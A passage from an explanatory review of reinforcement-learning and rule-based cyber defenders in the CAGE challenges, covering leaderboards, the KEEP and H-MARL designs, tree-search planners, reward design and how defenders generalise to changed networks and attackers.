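| 10 | Single PPO | −17.84 to −16.55 | −23.45 to −22.44 | −74.0 |
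| 11 | Hierarchical PPO | −15.90 to −15.47 | −30.74 to −28.31 | −75.7 |
| 12 | PPO ensemble | −22.63 to −21.54 | −26.05 to −25.04 | −81.8 |
| 13 | Single PPO | −31.26 to −29.12 | −22.79 to −21.63 | −95.4 |
| 14 | Hierarchical PPO | −17.75 to −17.12 | −59.25 to −56.19 | −119.7 |
| 15 | Single IMPALA | −20.53 to −18.90 | −55.28 to −54.29 | −122.3 |
| 16 | Single PPO, exploration bonus | −56.88 to −51.14 | −30.62 to −26.75 | −137.8 |
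| 17 | Deep Q-learning ensemble | −25.08 to −22.84 | −69.31 to −66.47 | −145.7 |

CardiffUni won because of its results against Meander, where it had the best average at every episode length. Against B-line, it was clearly behind Agent 2 in the 50-step and 100-step episodes. The top six total scores were within about four points of each other, and more than half of the winner's total came from the 100-step trials, so a scoring rule that weighted each episode length equally could have changed the order.

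The intervals show how precisely 1,000 episodes measure one trained defender, not how much the score would vary if a team trained the same design again. They also apply only to the contest's version of the code. When Bates and colleagues retrained CardiffUni's design after the organizers had fixed two bugs, its average score against B-line in 100-step episodes fell from −13.76 to −15.99.

### Which type of defender did best?

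The organizers received 18 entries and divided them into four classes. (Their text says they could evaluate 16, although their table lists 17.)

A single-agent entry uses one neural network against every attacker. A hierarchical entry has several specialists and a selector. An ensemble passes each observation to several networks and takes the action most of them vote for. The last class covers methods that don't use deep learning.

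The organizers concluded that hierarchical agents did best, followed by ensembles and then single agents. The sums in the table support that order, with medians of about −57 for the six hierarchical entries, −69 for the five ensembles and −85 for the six single agents. A single network has to compromise between B-line and Meander, while a hierarchy can include a separate policy trained for each.

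But different teams built the entries and made many other design choices, so this was not a controlled comparison. Agent 14 was hierarchical and still finished near the bottom. The contest also suited hierarchies unusually well, because entrants knew exactly which attackers to train specialists for.

The evidence on methods without deep learning is even weaker, because only one entry used such a method. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations of the game. The entry was so slow that the organizers completed only two episodes per trial, and it had the lowest score. One slow program is little evidence about planning methods in general, and later researchers returned to them.

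Le and Stadler trained a PPO defender that outscored CardiffUni's by also estimating the hidden state of the network. At each step it keeps a set of possible states, uses the simulator to play each one forward, and discards those that would not have produced the latest observation. The policy then acts on one of the remaining states. Over 100 steps, this defender averaged −12.82 against B-line and −11.56 against Meander, compared with −13.76 and −16.6 for CardiffUni.

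Le and Stadler's newer method had an advantage in the comparison because they trained and tested a separate policy for each of the two attackers, so their defender never had to work out which one it faced. The method also needs a simulator that reproduces the attacker's behavior, which a defender on a real network would not have.

### The drone network of Challenge 3

In Challenge 3, a team of defenders had to protect an ad hoc network of drones, which pass messages to one another instead of relying on fixed infrastructure. The links between the drones change constantly, so a working route may soon disappear.

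In the factory network, a single defender chose one action per step. With several defenders, each chooses its own action, which can affect the other defenders. The changing links also removed the fixed layout that the earlier entries had relied on. CardiffUni's defender, for example, could use a preset choice of decoys for each machine because the machines and their roles never changed.

TTCP thanked the participants but named no winner. Bates and colleagues report that the best entries used heuristics, or hand-written rules. As of October 2023, they knew of no published learned defender that did well enough on Challenge 3 to serve as a baseline for their experiments, so they used Challenge 2 instead.

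## How does CAGE Challenge 4 work, and which defenders scored best?

CAGE Challenge 4 returned to an enterprise network like the one in Challenge 2, but split the defense among five programs. The organizers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, designed it to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn to act as a team (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). They saw teams as an alternative to single defenders, which scale poorly to large networks. TTCP (2024) released the challenge on February 20, fixed bugs until March 29, and closed the competition on May 10.

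### The network and its five defenders

The fictional setting is a military base that coordinates drone patrols while a hostile country tries to disrupt them. TTCP divides the network into security zones. The headquarters has a public access zone, an administration zone and an office network. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. A contractor network controls the drones and connects to the base over the internet.

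Four defenders guard one deployed zone each, and the fifth guards all three headquarters zones. The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor network, which nobody defends. It always keeps a foothold there, so the defenders can only contain it. As the attacker spreads, it can have one program working in each zone.

At the start of each episode, CybORG randomly places one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone, for a total of 32 to 128 hosts. A position that holds a server in one episode may be empty in the next, whereas the factory network in Challenge 2 never changed.

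Each defender receives data only about its own zones. For a defender with one zone, the standard observation is a list of 92 numbers:

- 1 number gives the phase of the mission.
- 27 identify the subnet and show which connections are blocked and which should be.
- 32 mark suspicious processes and connections on up to 16 hosts.
- 32 hold messages from the other four defenders, which can send 8 bits each.

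The headquarters defender receives 210 numbers. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, count up to 242 possible actions for a single defender. They also point out that an alert appears only in the step when it occurs, so the defender's own code has to store it. All five defenders share one score, so each can lose points for an intrusion it could neither detect nor stop.

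Every host also has a simulated user, who works locally, contacts a service in the same or another zone, or does nothing. Working locally and contacting a service each have a 1 percent chance of triggering a false alert. Local work also carries a small risk of a phishing infection that lets the attacker in, and connecting to a compromised service can give the attacker a new foothold in the user's zone.

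### How the mission changes the penalties

An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. In Phase 1, every zone's mission has the same low priority. Deployed Network A's mission takes priority in Phase 2A, and Deployed Network B's in Phase 2B.

The three numbers in each cell below are the points the team loses when a user cannot do local work, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker compromises or shuts down a service. The attacker shuts down the critical operational service with an action called Impact.

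| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −1 / −3 |
| Contractor | 0 / −5 / −5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | −1 / −3 / −1 | −2 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −3 / −3 |
| Operational A | −1 / −1 / −1 | −10 / 0 / −10 | −1 / −1 / −1 |
| Restricted B | −1 / −3 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −2 / −1 / −3 |
| Operational B | −1 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −10 / 0 / −10 |

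The simulator also deducts a point for every Restore. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that this penalty is missing from the published tables.

During Phase 2A, the team loses 10 points each time a user in Operational Zone A tries to work and cannot, the same penalty as for a successful Impact there. A Restore takes the host offline while it runs. If a defender mistakenly restores a healthy machine in that zone and the user tries to work three times in the meantime, the team loses 30 points, compared with 3 in Phase 1. The Restore itself carries an additional penalty in both phases.

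The contractor row lists penalties for a network that no defender can protect. Singh and colleagues estimate that defenders lose about 60 points there in an average episode, so even an excellent team should expect a score well below zero.

Each phase also has a policy on which zones may communicate. During Phase 2A, for example, Operational Zone A should be cut off from every other zone, and Restricted Zone A should connect only to the headquarters. Defenders can block or allow traffic to match the policy. Simulated users attempt only permitted connections, so blocking a forbidden route should not interrupt them, but defenders lose points whenever a user needs a permitted route that is blocked.

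### Why timing matters more than in Challenge 2

Most actions in Challenge 4 take more than one step, whereas every action in Challenge 2 took one. An agent cannot cancel an action or start another until the current one finishes.

| Defender's action | Steps | Attacker's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Search a subnet for hosts | 1 |
| Analyze | 2 | Scan a host's services aggressively | 1 |
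| Place a decoy | 2 | Scan a host's services stealthily | 3 |
| Remove | 3 | Exploit a service | 4 |
| Restore | 5 | Escalate privileges, check for decoys, use Impact or degrade services | 2 each |

Monitor runs automatically at every step.

A defender takes seven steps to run Analyze on a host and then restore it, and an attacker takes at least seven to scan a host, exploit it and become administrator. While a defender works on one host, it cannot respond to an alert from another, and the headquarters defender may have up to 48 hosts to watch.

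The attacker can choose between an aggressive scan, which has a 75 percent chance of raising an alert, and a slower, stealthy scan, which has a 25 percent chance. It can also check whether a service is a decoy, but the check misses half of all decoys and wrongly flags a tenth of real services.

### How the stock attacker chooses its moves

The official scores all come from games against one scripted attacker, the stock attacker. It tracks whether it has only discovered each host, scanned it, gained user-level access or gained administrator access. It picks a host at random, then draws its next action from fixed probabilities that depend on the host's state and on whether it has already searched that host's subnet for other machines.

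Rice and colleagues list the probabilities:

| Host's state | Subnet not yet searched | Subnet already searched |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Search subnet 50%, aggressive scan 25%, stealthy scan 25% | Aggressive scan 50%, stealthy scan 50% |
| Scanned | Search subnet 25%, check for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | Check for decoys 25%, exploit 75% |
| User-level access | Search subnet 50%, escalate 50% | Escalate 100% |
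| Administrator access | Search subnet 50%, Impact 25%, degrade services 25% | Impact 50%, degrade services 50% |

The random draws make every attack different, unlike B-line's attacks in Challenge 2. But the stock attacker follows no plan, and its probabilities never change in response to the defenders. It may gain administrator access to an important server and then spend its next turns on an unrelated laptop. Entrants could train their defenders against the same attacker that TTCP used for scoring.

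### The final leaderboard

TTCP ran each entry for 100 episodes and ranked the entries by average score. The leaderboard has 14 entries. The table shows the leaderboard scores that Rice and colleagues report and the published score of H-MARL Expert, a defender released after the contest.

| Defender | Place | Average score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry | 1 | −113.81 | Hand-written rules |
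| Second entry | 2 | −118.46 | Hand-written rules |
| H-MARL Expert | Not entered | −129.53 | Learned sub-policies, chosen by a rule |
| KEEP | 5 | −193.68 | Learned graph network |
| Doing nothing | Not entered | −6592.68 | None |

KEEP lost 70 percent more points than the leading entry. The two look almost equal when compared with doing nothing, since the leader avoided 98.3 percent of that loss and KEEP avoided 97.1 percent. But doing nothing is a weak baseline, because it lets the attacker spread unopposed for 500 steps. The top two entries were only 4.65 points apart, which may be too close to show that one was better, given how much scores vary between runs.

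King, Bowman and Huang (2025), who built KEEP, report in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that it was the highest-placed entry that did not rely on heuristics. The four entries above it therefore used hand-written rules, even though the organizers had designed the contest to test learned teams. According to King and colleagues, the organizers concluded that most other learned teams did badly because they could not adapt to a network that changed between episodes.

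Rice and colleagues, citing the organizers' paper, report that one of the winner's rules keeps a host flagged after an alert until a defender uses Remove or Restore on it. Without this rule, a defender could miss alerts, because an alert disappears from the observation after one step and a defender may be busy for five.

The organizers' paper reports results for the best entry from each of the top four teams. KEEP placed fifth but is included because teams could submit several entries.

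### How KEEP turns an observation into an action

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so its designers have to retrain it if the computer network it defends gains a host. KEEP avoids this by representing the observation as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links.

Hosts, subnets, files and open connections are nodes in the graph. A host's node records facts such as its operating system and whether it is a server, while a file's node records its type, its permissions and whether it is digitally signed. Links show which files and connections belong to a host and which hosts share a subnet. The graph changes as the defender acts. The Analyze action adds nodes for the files it finds, and placing a decoy adds a connection node marked as a decoy.

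The graph then passes through two layers of a graph convolutional network. Each layer gives every node *i* a new list of numbers:

**h**ᵢ′ = σ(*W* · mean(**h**ⱼ) + *b*)

The mean covers the node and its direct neighbors. Training sets the weights *W* and *b*, which are the same for every node. σ is a simple nonlinear function. After the first layer, a host's numbers also reflect the files and connections attached to it. After the second, they also reflect the other hosts on its subnet, which are two links away.

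Two layers are not enough to carry information between distant hosts, so KEEP also maintains a summary of the whole graph. KEEP calculates a contribution and a weight for each host, averages the weighted contributions and adds the result to the summary. It also adds the current mission phase. The summary helps the policy decide whether to deal with a suspicious laptop when a server elsewhere may be in worse condition.

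To choose an action, KEEP attaches the summary to each host's numbers and feeds the result through a small neural network, which gives each host four scores, one each for Analyze, Remove, Restore and placing a decoy. The same learned weights therefore produce 20 scores for a zone with 5 hosts and 64 for a zone with 16. For links between subnets, KEEP multiplies the two subnets' numbers together and produces one score for blocking traffic and another for allowing it.

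Finally, KEEP converts all the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one action at random. If the only options were restoring a server (score 2), analyzing it (score 1) and placing a decoy elsewhere (score 0), KEEP would choose them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the defender is still busy with an earlier action, KEEP skips the choice and waits.

The five defenders also exchange messages. For each of its subnets, a defender sends one bit to report whether any host appears compromised and a second bit to distinguish "no compromise" from no message. The other defenders add both bits to the subnet's node in their own graphs.

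King and colleagues trained five separate copies of the policy with PPO, one for each defender. After training, the defender of the largest part of the network used Analyze more often, while the other four focused on firewall rules.

The flexible design scores slightly worse when the network never changes. In the six main trials of Challenge 2, King and colleagues' version of it scored a total of −60.14, and CardiffUni scored −54.57. A version tied to a fixed list of hosts scored −57.30, but it would not have worked in Challenge 4.

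### How H-MARL Expert turns an observation into an action

Singh and colleagues at Northeastern University and Dartmouth College developed H-MARL (hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning) with DARPA funding. H-MARL Expert divides a defender's job into investigation and recovery and trains a separate sub-policy for each. A fixed rule decides which sub-policy acts.

The defender first adds two kinds of information to the standard observation. One is a memory of alerts, which keeps each alert until a recovery action has dealt with it. The other is a list of indicators of compromise, which are stronger signs that an attacker is present. Each host receives one of four values:

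- 0 means that the defender has found no indicator.
- 1 means a malicious file with administrator access.
- 2 means a malicious file with user-level access.
- 3 means that the host has tried to contact a decoy.

If these values include an indicator for any host in the defender's zones, the rule selects the recovery sub-policy. Otherwise, it selects the investigation sub-policy. The chosen sub-policy receives only the information relevant to its task and picks both the action and the host. While an action is in progress, the defender can only wait.

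In a hypothetical example, the attacker breaks into a server in Restricted Zone A and sets off an alert. The alert goes into memory, but it isn't an indicator of compromise, so the rule selects the investigation sub-policy. That sub-policy runs Analyze on the server and, after two steps, finds a malicious file with user-level access. The server's value becomes 2, and the rule switches to the recovery sub-policy, which can use Remove, a three-step action. If the file had administrator access, Remove would fail, and the defender would need Restore, which takes five steps. If the alert had come from a user's ordinary work, Analyze would have found no malicious file, and the defender would have lost two steps but kept the server online.

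Singh and colleagues trained the sub-policies with PPO and kept the rule for choosing among them fixed. Each sub-policy learned only from the steps in which the rule selected it. The five defenders trained separately, and each judged its progress from its own part of the network, but they shared the team's reward.

The added information improved the reward in tests with an ordinary single-policy defender. Remembering alerts improved it by 12 percent, including malicious files by a further 42 percent, and including contact with decoys by another 11 percent.

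Singh and colleagues then gave the same information to several designs and compared their average scores over 100 episodes:

| Design | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert: fixed rule, learned sub-policies | −129.53 | 44.60 |
| Single policy per defender | −179.80 | 92.98 |
| H-MARL Meta: learned selector, sub-policies trained beforehand | −181.62 | 65.85 |
| Selector and sub-policies trained together | −237.61 | 102.60 |

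The fixed rule did better than either learned selector. One reason is that a selector cannot learn when to choose recovery while the recovery sub-policy is still making poor choices. Training the sub-policies first removed that problem and improved the learned selector by 56 points, but it still did no better than the single policy.

H-MARL Expert also wasted fewer recoveries. Of the machines it cleaned or restored, 73 percent were infected, compared with 27 percent for the single policy. This fits the rule that allows recovery only after the defender finds strong evidence.

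The best version never changes the firewalls. Singh and colleagues tried adding a third sub-policy to control traffic, but they could not find a good fixed rule for when to use it, because blocking the attacker can also block users. The rule they settled on chose traffic control a quarter of the time when there was no indicator of compromise, and training became unstable. The learned selector handled the third sub-policy better, so a fixed rule may be an advantage only when its designers already know the right choice.

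### Why these two became the baselines

KEEP and Singh and colleagues' H-MARL Expert are the defenders that other researchers can run, because both teams released their code and trained weights. Rice and colleagues found that none of the four entries ranked above KEEP had released either. H-MARL Expert's published score would have earned third place in the contest.

Rice and colleagues identify four papers from 2026 that use one or both of these defenders as baselines. Two propose new defenders, and two test attacks. Using these baselines makes experiments easier to repeat, but it lowers the standard that a new defender has to meet. For example, a defender that averages −125 would beat both baselines but still score below two sets of hand-written rules from 2024.

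## How much of the defenders' success comes from learning?

Learning accounts for less of the defenders' success than their scores suggest. Hand-written rules beat the fully trained teams on the drone network and in Challenge 4. On the Challenge 2 network, a planner that needed no training did about as well as CardiffUni's trained defender. The best trained defenders also include hand-designed parts, such as H-MARL Expert's fixed rule for choosing a sub-policy. Training does help, and the clearest estimate of how much comes from the drone network, where one team built both rule-based and trained defenders.

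### Rules against learning on the drone network

In Challenge 3, all 18 drones carry dormant malware from the factory. At each step, the malware has a 5 percent chance of activating on a random drone, where it replaces the defender and begins to infect neighbors, flood the network, or block or intercept messages. The team loses a point for each message that doesn't get through safely, up to 9,000 points in a 500-step episode. Even without malware, the average score is −355.3, because simulated users sometimes message a drone that no route can reach.

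Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023), in *Canaries and Whistles*, wrote a set of rules called Canary for this network. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step. When a drone's signal stops, its neighbors treat it as taken over by the malware. They usually block its traffic, try to retake control, and then reopen the connection. They also pass a warning through the swarm. A drone with nothing to repair removes any new intruder from its own system, which takes up about 80 percent of its moves. Canary led the contest's preliminary results in July 2023.

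The team then trained PPO defenders for the same task and scored each design over 1,000 episodes.

| Defenders on the 18 drones | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −8292.1 |
| Best of four simple rules supplied with the challenge | −7396.8 |
| PPO, standard observation | −7617.8 |
| PPO, redesigned observation | −6884.4 |
| PPO, standard observation plus messages between drones | −6745.3 |
| Canary | −1577.7 |
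| 7 Canary drones and 11 trained drones | −1487.9 |

Plain PPO did worse than a rule that always takes the same action, partly because the standard observation covers only the current step. A drone can detect that a signal has stopped only if it has a record of the earlier signal. The redesigned observation therefore included which neighbors Canary classified as needing repair. Scores improved, but even with this information the trained team lost more than four times as many points as Canary.

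Training worked much better when the learners started out among experts. Hicks and colleagues placed one learner in a swarm of Canary drones and gradually raised the number of learners to 14, after which performance declined. At best, with 11 trained drones, learning reduced the points lost by about 6 percent compared with Canary alone. The trained drones still relied on Canary's signals to find infected neighbors. A better training method might have achieved more. The team did not try centralized training, in which the learners share information while they practice, and thought large gains unlikely without it.

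### Planning instead of training

A planner chooses each move by simulating what might follow, instead of consulting a trained policy. The only planner entered in Challenge 2 was too slow to finish the evaluation. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, made planning practical on that network by reducing the number of moves to consider. Their method, C-POMCP, has three stages in every step:

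1. It keeps a sample of network states that could explain the alerts so far, much as Le and Stadler's defender does.
2. It discards moves that cannot help, using a graph of which variables affect which others. For example, it will not place a decoy that is already running, restore a host it believes is clean, or analyze a host it believes is compromised. This makes the search 90 to 95 percent smaller.
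3. It simulates many continuations of the remaining moves and picks the move with the best average result.

In the third stage, the planner has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. It simulates the move with the highest value of

average score + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of simulations from the current position, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* sets how strongly the planner favors neglected moves. Suppose that *c* is 5 and the planner has run 100 simulations. A Restore has averaged −14 over 80 of them, and a decoy has averaged −15 over the other 20. The values are −12.8 for the Restore and −12.6 for the decoy, so the planner tries the decoy next even though its average is worse.

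The table gives average scores over 100 steps, with standard deviations across three random seeds. Both planners searched for 30 seconds per step. In the last column, the attacker is B-line or Meander with equal probability.

| Defender | B-line | Meander | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni (trained) | −13.69 ± 0.53 | −17.16 ± 4.41 | −15.28 ± 4.18 |
| C-POMCP | −13.32 ± 0.18 | −16.05 ± 0.96 | −14.68 ± 1.02 |
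| Same planner without the discarding stage | −29.51 ± 2.00 | −44.27 ± 1.13 | −36.89 ± 2.49 |

C-POMCP is slightly ahead in every column, but Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that not all their differences are statistically significant. The planner therefore appears to have matched the trained defender. It can't do so without the second stage, which more than halves the loss.

The planner's advantage in computing time depends on how long the defender will run. CardiffUni's defender took 2,000 minutes to train but needs only about a ten-thousandth of a second per decision. The planner needs no training, but at 30 seconds per step, a 100-step episode takes 50 minutes, so 40 episodes take as long as CardiffUni's training. Hammar and colleagues call their method two orders of magnitude more efficient, which is reasonable if the aim is a good defense quickly, but less so if the defender will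 run for months.

They also report a test in which the layout of the user and enterprise subnets changed between episodes. CardiffUni's average against B-line fell to −429, while the planner's was −13.32. However, the planner's mean and standard deviation are identical to those for the fixed network, so these figures may not come from a separate run.

This method also relies heavily on human knowledge. The team built its model from the Challenge 2 source code, and the planner needs a simulator that reproduces the network and the attacker. The method provably converges on the best possible defense if it has unlimited search time and an exact version of the discarding stage, but the team could only approximate that stage.

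*ACDZero* (2026) applied planning to Challenge 4 as well, reporting a score of −150.03 for a defender based on tree search. This score falls between those of KEEP and H-MARL Expert and is worse than those of the two leading sets of rules. However, Rice and colleagues found that the published comparisons omit details needed to rank such scores with confidence.

### Hand-built parts inside trained defenders

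HC-MARL, another Challenge 4 defender from 2026, uses an action mask, which limits the policy's choices to hosts with signs of compromise. It scored −146.2 with the mask and −388.5 without it. The designers' decision about which hosts to consider therefore added 242 points to the score, more than the gap between KEEP and the winning rules.

This result shows that the trained policy relied heavily on the mask, but not that the mask alone would be enough to defend the network. A useful comparison would be a policy that picks at random among the permitted actions. If it scored close to −146, training would have contributed little.

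H-MARL Expert's fixed rule, which outscored a learned selector, depends on a similar idea. People gave both defenders the principle of not cleaning up a host without evidence.

More accurate recovery does not guarantee a higher score, though. Rice and colleagues used a hand-written rule to override KEEP. By KEEP's own standard, 65.2 percent of the rule's recoveries were justified, compared with 45.6 percent of KEEP's. Yet when the rule waited for busy defenders to finish before issuing orders, its score was not clearly different from KEEP's.

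Restricting the choices may also matter less on a smaller network. In Challenge 2, a single-network PPO entry with a mask scored a total of −72.2 over six trials, while a plain PPO entry scored −74.0. Different teams built the two entries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What do the trained defenders actually do?

A defender's score does not show which of its actions helped. The organizers' paper, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, counted actions and concluded that CardiffUni relied mainly on Analyze and Remove. Claypoole and colleagues then recorded the true state of every host before and after each action and got a very different result.

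About 56 percent of CardiffUni's actions were Removes. Remove can only work on hosts where the attacker has user-level access, and Removes on those hosts made up 0.26 percent of its actions, or fewer than one Remove in 200. Remove carries no penalty, so a defender can use it freely when no other action is more useful. On a real network, a program that constantly tried to kill processes on healthy machines would be a serious nuisance.

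Decoys and Restore actions provided the defense that mattered. Mindrake, which came third, used decoys as its default action, and every exploit against its enterprise servers encountered at least one decoy. Decoys sharply reduced the number of exploits that immediately gave the attacker administrator access, but often increased the number that gave user-level access. When the attacker broke into an enterprise server, both defenders typically restored it immediately, and they usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps.

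Roughly 65 to 70 percent of these Restores were unnecessary because the attacker had only user-level access, so Remove would have worked without the 1-point penalty. The trained defenders had learned to respond quickly, but not to choose Remove when it was sufficient.

Training also appears to have produced strategies suited to the opponent. The second-placed entry mostly used one type of decoy against B-line, which keeps repeating its plan, but it placed a wider variety of decoys and used more Restores against Meander.

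The scripted attackers deserve some of the credit for the defenders' scores. Claypoole and colleagues found that 40 to 45 percent of the attackers' attempts to escalate privileges were on hosts where they already had administrator access, and about 40 percent of their service scans repeated earlier ones. Every wasted move gave the defender a free step. (The study reproduced the contest's results only qualitatively, so these percentages may not match the official runs exactly.)

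### Does a simpler reward produce a better defender?

People also design the reward. A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step, as the Challenge 2 penalties do. A sparse reward depends only on whether the defender has reached a goal or completely failed to reach it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares the two in Yawning Titan and in MiniCAGE, the lightweight version of the Challenge 2 environment, with 25 defenders trained for each combination of reward and setting.

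The team compared defenders trained on different rewards by counting compromised nodes. For each step, it used the higher of two counts, one made during the step and one at its end. An end-of-step count alone would miss a node that the attacker captured and the defender cleaned within the same step.

The Yawning Titan networks had 2 to 50 nodes in a line. The averages below cover all network sizes and three turn orders (attacker first, defender first and random).

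| Reward in each step | Type | Average number of compromised nodes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | Sparse | 2.00 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | Sparse | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | Dense | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised node | Dense | 6.29 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | Sparse | 10.29 |

Two of the sparse rewards did best, and the third did worst. A defender penalized only for total defeat gets less feedback as it improves, because total defeat becomes rare. Rewarding the defender for a clean network gives it frequent feedback, since every episode starts with one.

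The difference was largest on the 50-node network. When the attacker moved first, all 25 defenders trained on each of the two best rewards found the optimal policy, while none trained on a dense reward did. But the successful defenders just restored a node in every one of the 100 steps. The sparse rewards do not penalize Restore actions, so the disruption they caused did not lower the defenders' scores. These results show that a sparse reward can make a good policy easier to find in Yawning Titan, but they do not show that the network was usable while the defender was running.

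MiniCAGE is a better test because the defender has 145 actions. The table compares defenders trained on a sparse positive reward with others trained on the standard Challenge 2 reward, all playing against B-line for 100 steps.

| Average per episode | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Administrator access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
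| Administrator access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restores | 66.33 | 85.58 |

The sparse reward gave a point only while no host was compromised and the attacker remained in the user subnet. Defenders trained on it mostly restored user machines and kept the attacker away from the servers. The standard reward penalizes a Restore ten times as much as one step of administrator access to a user machine, and defenders trained on it mostly restored enterprise hosts. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse-reward strategy better aligned with security because user machines have the fewest privileges. However, it allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server.

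The sparse reward had a small overall advantage in MiniCAGE, with an average of 1.29 hosts compromised, compared with 1.41 under the standard reward. But in the worst 5 percent of cases, more hosts were compromised under the sparse reward, 3.11 compared with 2.02.

On the contest's scale, the defenders trained with a sparse reward averaged about −137 per episode, and those trained with the standard reward averaged about −99. The two plain PPO entries in the contest averaged about −17 and −30 against the same attacker. Bates and colleagues did not tune the default training settings, so their experiments do not show whether a sparse reward would improve a contest-quality defender.

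### Changing a defender's priorities after training

A reward also fixes a defender's priorities, so an operator who wants different ones normally has to retrain it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tried to avoid retraining by adjusting a trained defender's choices while it runs. They extended the Challenge 2 network to 16 hosts, including a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server. They linked these three servers to the standard goals of information security: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping services running).

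The method combines two policies. One is an ordinary PPO policy trained on the contest's reward. The other favors actions that models predict will protect the operator's chosen goal. The probability of each action is

π = (1 − α)π_trained + απ_goal

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the trained policy gives a 10 percent probability to restoring the database server, and the goal policy gives it 70 percent. With α at 0.5, the combined probability is 40 percent. An adaptive version switches between the two policies according to what the defender observes.

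Mujtaba and colleagues report that the adaptive version protected the chosen goals significantly better and preserved the defender's core performance. They also report that the approach worked on networks of up to 61 hosts and against different attackers, while building the goals into the training reward failed on larger networks.

The team removed the three servers from the reward, so the trained policy had no direct incentive to protect them and the method had plenty of room to help. The measure of success is also flawed, because a defender earns credit when it prevents or repairs damage to one of these servers, but none when the attacker never gets that far. A defender that stops intrusions early could therefore appear less aligned with the operator's goals than one that repeatedly repairs the same server.

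## Do trained defenders hold up on new networks and against new attackers?

Trained defenders often do much worse when the network or the attacker changes even slightly. On the Challenge 2 network, swapping two servers made six contest entries lose between 1.9 and 3.1 times as many points. Policies that represent the network as a graph do far better on new layouts. New attackers are a harder problem. In Challenge 4, a few hand-made changes to the stock attacker's script multiplied the losses of both KEEP and H-MARL Expert by about six. An attacker trained against a retrained copy of KEEP multiplied that copy's losses by ten.

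### Why a fixed-length input ties a policy to one network

An ordinary Challenge 2 defender receives 52 bits, four for each of the 13 machines, always in the same order. The bits don't show which machine is the operational server, so the defender has to learn from experience that trouble at one position in the list leads to heavy losses. Its neural network encodes this in the weights for that position.

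In simplified form, a fixed-length policy calculates how urgently to restore machine *i* as

urgency*ᵢ* = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₁₃*x*₁₃

where *xⱼ* is what the defender observes about machine *j*, and training sets a separate weight *w* for each pair of positions. If an administrator reorders the list, the weights stay where they were. An alert on the operational server may now get the response that the defender learned for a laptop. If the organization adds a machine, the policy cannot run at all, because it would need 56 inputs instead of 52 and 156 actions instead of 145.

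The alternative is to use one function for every machine:

urgency*ᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ*, *g*)

Here *xᵢ* has to describe the machine itself, for example that it is a server, and *g* summarizes the whole network. If two machines swap places in the list, their urgencies swap with them, so the defender still restores the same machine. A new machine only adds one more calculation. Researchers call this kind of policy entity-based when it takes as input a separate record for each machine or other object. A graph policy such as KEEP also uses the links between the records.

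Sharing the function forces the policy to treat two machines alike if they have identical records and similar connections, even if one is much more important. A fixed-length policy can learn the difference from their positions in its input, which may be why it often scores slightly better on the network it trained on.

A cruder solution is to give the defender only summary figures for the whole network, such as the percentage of machines that are compromised. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in a modified CyberBattleSim, where agents given such figures handled unfamiliar networks much better than agents given a list of bits for each host.

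### Small changes to the Challenge 2 network

Wolk and colleagues, a team at Apple, built six of the Challenge 2 entries, including the one that finished second. After the contest, they tested all six on three altered versions of the network without retraining them:

- They swapped four user machines, which changed the operating system at each position and the order in which the attacker discovered new hosts.
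- They swapped two enterprise servers, which changed the operating systems but not the attacker's route.
- They added routes, so that each of four user machines led the attacker to two enterprise servers instead of one.

The table gives each defender's total over the six main trials.

| Defender (contest place) | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
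| Ensemble of PPO ensembles (2) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| PPO ensemble (6) | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Single PPO, transfer learning (8) | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Single PPO, transfer learning and a learned embedding (9) | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Single PPO (10) | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Hierarchical PPO (14) | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

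(The −166.2 for the second-placed entry may be a misprint, since its six published averages for that network add up to −140.9.)

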